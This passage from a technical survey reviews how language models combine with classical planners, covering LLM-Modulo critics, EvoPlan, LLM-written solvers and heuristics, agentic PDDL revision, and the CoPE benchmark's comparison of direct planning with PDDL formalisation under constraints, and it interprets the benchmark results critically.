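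The results on a travel-planning benchmark were similarly mixed. With the best earlier prompting methods, GPT-3.5 Turbo had succeeded 0.7% of the time. Adding critics to check budgets and other requirements raised its performance about sixfold within ten rounds, which would still be only about 4%. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a classical planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can solve. Their case for LLM-Modulo therefore depends on problems that do not fit a planner's language.

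A newer system for robots, *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026), supports this division. EvoPlan keeps a collection of candidate plans, which a language model repeatedly repairs. VAL reports the first impossible action and its missing precondition, and EvoPlan favors plans in which a larger share of the actions can be carried out before the first failure. Fast Downward solved all the household tasks and Blocksworld problems whose goals used the same terms as the actions, so EvoPlan could at best equal it.

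EvoPlan did much better than Fast Downward when the goal and the actions used different terms, for example when a goal asked for something "heated" and the available action was "toast". It solved 98 to 100% of such tasks, while Fast Downward solved 44% of the household tasks and none of the Blocksworld ones. This advantage comes mainly from having a language model first rewrite the goal in the terms of the actions. Fast Downward could probably solve many of these tasks if given the rewritten goals. EvoPlan's guarantee covers only the rewritten goal, so it has the same weakness as LLM+P.

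### Writing one program for a whole domain

LLM+P and LLM-Modulo call the model for every problem. Katz, Kokel and colleagues argue in their 2026 position paper, *Planning in the LLM Era*, that it is better to use the model once to build a solver for a whole domain. People can then test the solver, maintain it and run it on any number of problems with little compute.

Other methods call a language model at every step of a search. Liu and colleagues tested one, Tree of Thoughts, in which GPT-4 lists the possible actions and ranks the partial plans. Tree of Thoughts found valid plans for 5% of the Blocksworld problems and 20% of the Grippers problems, and for none in the other five domains, mostly because it ran out of time. To reduce the number of calls, such methods often limit the depth or width of the search, so they can miss a plan that exists.

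A model can write different parts of a solver, and the guarantee depends on which part:

- **Search components.** In a method called Thought of Search, the model writes code that generates the states reachable in one step and recognises the goal. An ordinary search algorithm does the rest. A mistake in this code can lead to invalid plans, so a later version tests the code automatically and returns the failures to the model.
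- **A heuristic.** Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had models write heuristics for PDDL domains. The planner still takes its actions from the PDDL file, so a bad heuristic can slow the search but cannot make a plan invalid.
- **A solution procedure.** Silver and colleagues (2024) asked a model to summarise a domain, describe a strategy for it in words, and then turn the strategy into code. They returned errors from test problems so that the model could correct the program. Such a program needs no search, but success on the test problems does not prove that it works on all others.

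A heuristic written for one domain can be better than a general one. In Spanner, for example, LAMA's estimates mislead the search, but a heuristic written for the domain could compare the number of loose nuts with the number of usable spanners the worker has or can still reach. The search would then avoid states in which the worker has left too many spanners behind.

According to Katz and colleagues, Silver and colleagues' procedures work remarkably well in some domains, but in others the strategy itself is wrong, so correcting the code does not help. A follow-up method therefore has the model write the strategy as pseudocode and work through it on sample problems before writing the program.

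The procedures in Chen and colleagues' experiment solved every test problem in three domains, even without meaningful names, which gives an idea of how well such programs can do. Miconic, one of the three, suits this approach particularly well because a program can repeat the same loop for each passenger without losing track of anyone. A working program is therefore good evidence that the model knows a general method. It does not show whether the model can carry out that method itself, or whether the model devised the method or remembered it.

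Writing a solver once makes the most sense when many problems share a domain, and little sense for a single unusual problem. Katz and colleagues also point out that current methods usually assume someone has already decided which facts describe a state. Deciding this in advance is difficult for a task such as paying all of one's friends through an app, where the number of friends is unknown at the start and each response arrives only after a request. Code can handle this with loops and conditions, which classical PDDL plans lack.

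### Agents that revise PDDL

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, first published in December 2025 and later extended to newer models, describes an agent system, in which a model uses tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. The system needs no human-written domain file. A language model turns an English description into a structured summary and then into PDDL domain and problem files, which a planner tries to solve. Based on the error messages, the model then either calls a specialised prompt, such as one for repairing syntax or finding missing constraints, or writes a new prompt for the case. It can revise the files up to four times.

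The table shows average success rates in three runs on PlanBench, with 50 problems per set.

| Problem set | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Logistics with misleading names | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

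Without a planner, GPT-5.4 averaged only about 28%, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on the same sets. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.4 answered with little or no reasoning, so 28% is a poor estimate of what it can do. Its results with the planner still show that it could correctly describe many problems that it did not solve directly.

The scoring method adds some uncertainty. GPT-5-mini compared each plan with a reference answer, whereas VAL would have accepted any valid plan. When GPT-5-mini judged the same direct answers from GPT-5.4 three times, the PlanBench scores varied by 6 to 10 percentage points. That variation is far too small to explain a rise from 7% to 100%, but it makes the tiny differences for Gemini 3 Flash in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* meaningless.

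On Sokoban problems with very long corridors, adding PDDL sometimes made results worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 78% to 20% and Gemini 3 Flash from 76% to 68%, while GPT-5 rose from 34% to 40%. A model that can already solve a problem gains little from a planner, and may lose a correct answer through a mistake in the PDDL. Models that were weaker at planning directly had more to gain. GPT-5-mini improved from 26% to 68.7% in Floortile and from 0% to 34% in Childsnack.

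Access to a simulator doesn't guarantee an improvement either. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, the agents did worse than the best model that wrote whole plans.

### Planning and formalising the same problems

*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) compares the two roles directly by giving the same models the same problems in both. In its benchmark, CoPE, a model writes either a plan or both PDDL files for a planner. VAL checks every plan against correct files that the model does not see, so a wrong translation normally counts as a failure.

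CoPE also adds a handwritten constraint, usually one sentence long, to each problem. One constraint forbids putting a certain block on another, and a second requires the yellow block to move immediately after the red one. The table shows the percentage of 100 Blocksworld problems solved, first without and then with a constraint. Problems in the ordinary and renamed sets have 2 to 15 blocks.

| Model and role | Ordinary names | 50 blocks | Renamed |
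|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planning | 98 → 59 | 97 → 42 | 88 → 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, formalising | 97 → 60 | 72 → 29 | 100 → 31 |
| DeepSeek R1, planning | 91 → 54 | 44 → 31 | 24 → 15 |
| DeepSeek R1, formalising | 69 → 40 | 48 → 13 | 78 → 20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning, planning | 92 → 48 | 68 → 25 | 33 → 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning, formalising | 65 → 39 | 29 → 18 | 100 → 30 |
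| DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning, planning | 47 → 8 | 4 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning, formalising | 69 → 21 | 48 → 11 | 99 → 19 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that formalising holds up better than planning as problems grow. This is true of DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning, which solved 48 of the 50-block problems as a formaliser and four as a planner. But Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning did much better when they planned directly. A formaliser has to copy dozens of facts without a mistake, and the solver then has to solve a large problem within the time limit.

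Without reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2 described 99 of the 100 renamed problems well enough for a planner to solve them, but wrote a valid plan for only one. It could state what each action requires and changes, so its failure to produce valid plans in a single answer did not come from misreading the rules.

Still, the renamed set was probably easier to translate. All the models formalised it better than the ordinary set, and the small model Qwen2.5-32B scored 89% on it, compared with 4% on the ordinary set. Meaningless names cannot by themselves make translation easier, so the descriptions must have differed in other ways. The renamed ones may list each action's preconditions and effects explicitly, as PlanBench's mystery prompts do, which would leave the model little to work out.

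Constraints remove this advantage because the model has to change the rules as well as copy them. To forbid placing block b1 on b2, for example, it can invent a predicate for forbidden pairs, make "stack" check it, and add the pair to the initial state. Adding constraints to the renamed problems lowered Gemini's score as a formaliser from 100% to 31%. The score rose to 55% when Gemini first wrote the files without the constraint and then edited them to include it, so part of the difficulty was writing the files and applying the constraint at the same time.

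A more expressive language did not solve the problem. PDDL 3.0 can state some of the constraints directly, but Gemini solved 58% of the constrained problems with ordinary names using PDDL 3.0 and 60% using standard PDDL. On ordinary problems without constraints, it solved 97% using PDDL but only 42% when it wrote code for Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver. Huang and colleagues suggest that PDDL describes planning problems more naturally than code for Z3 does, and that models have seen too little PDDL 3.0 in training. A formaliser's score therefore depends on how well the model knows the target language as well as how well it understands the problem.
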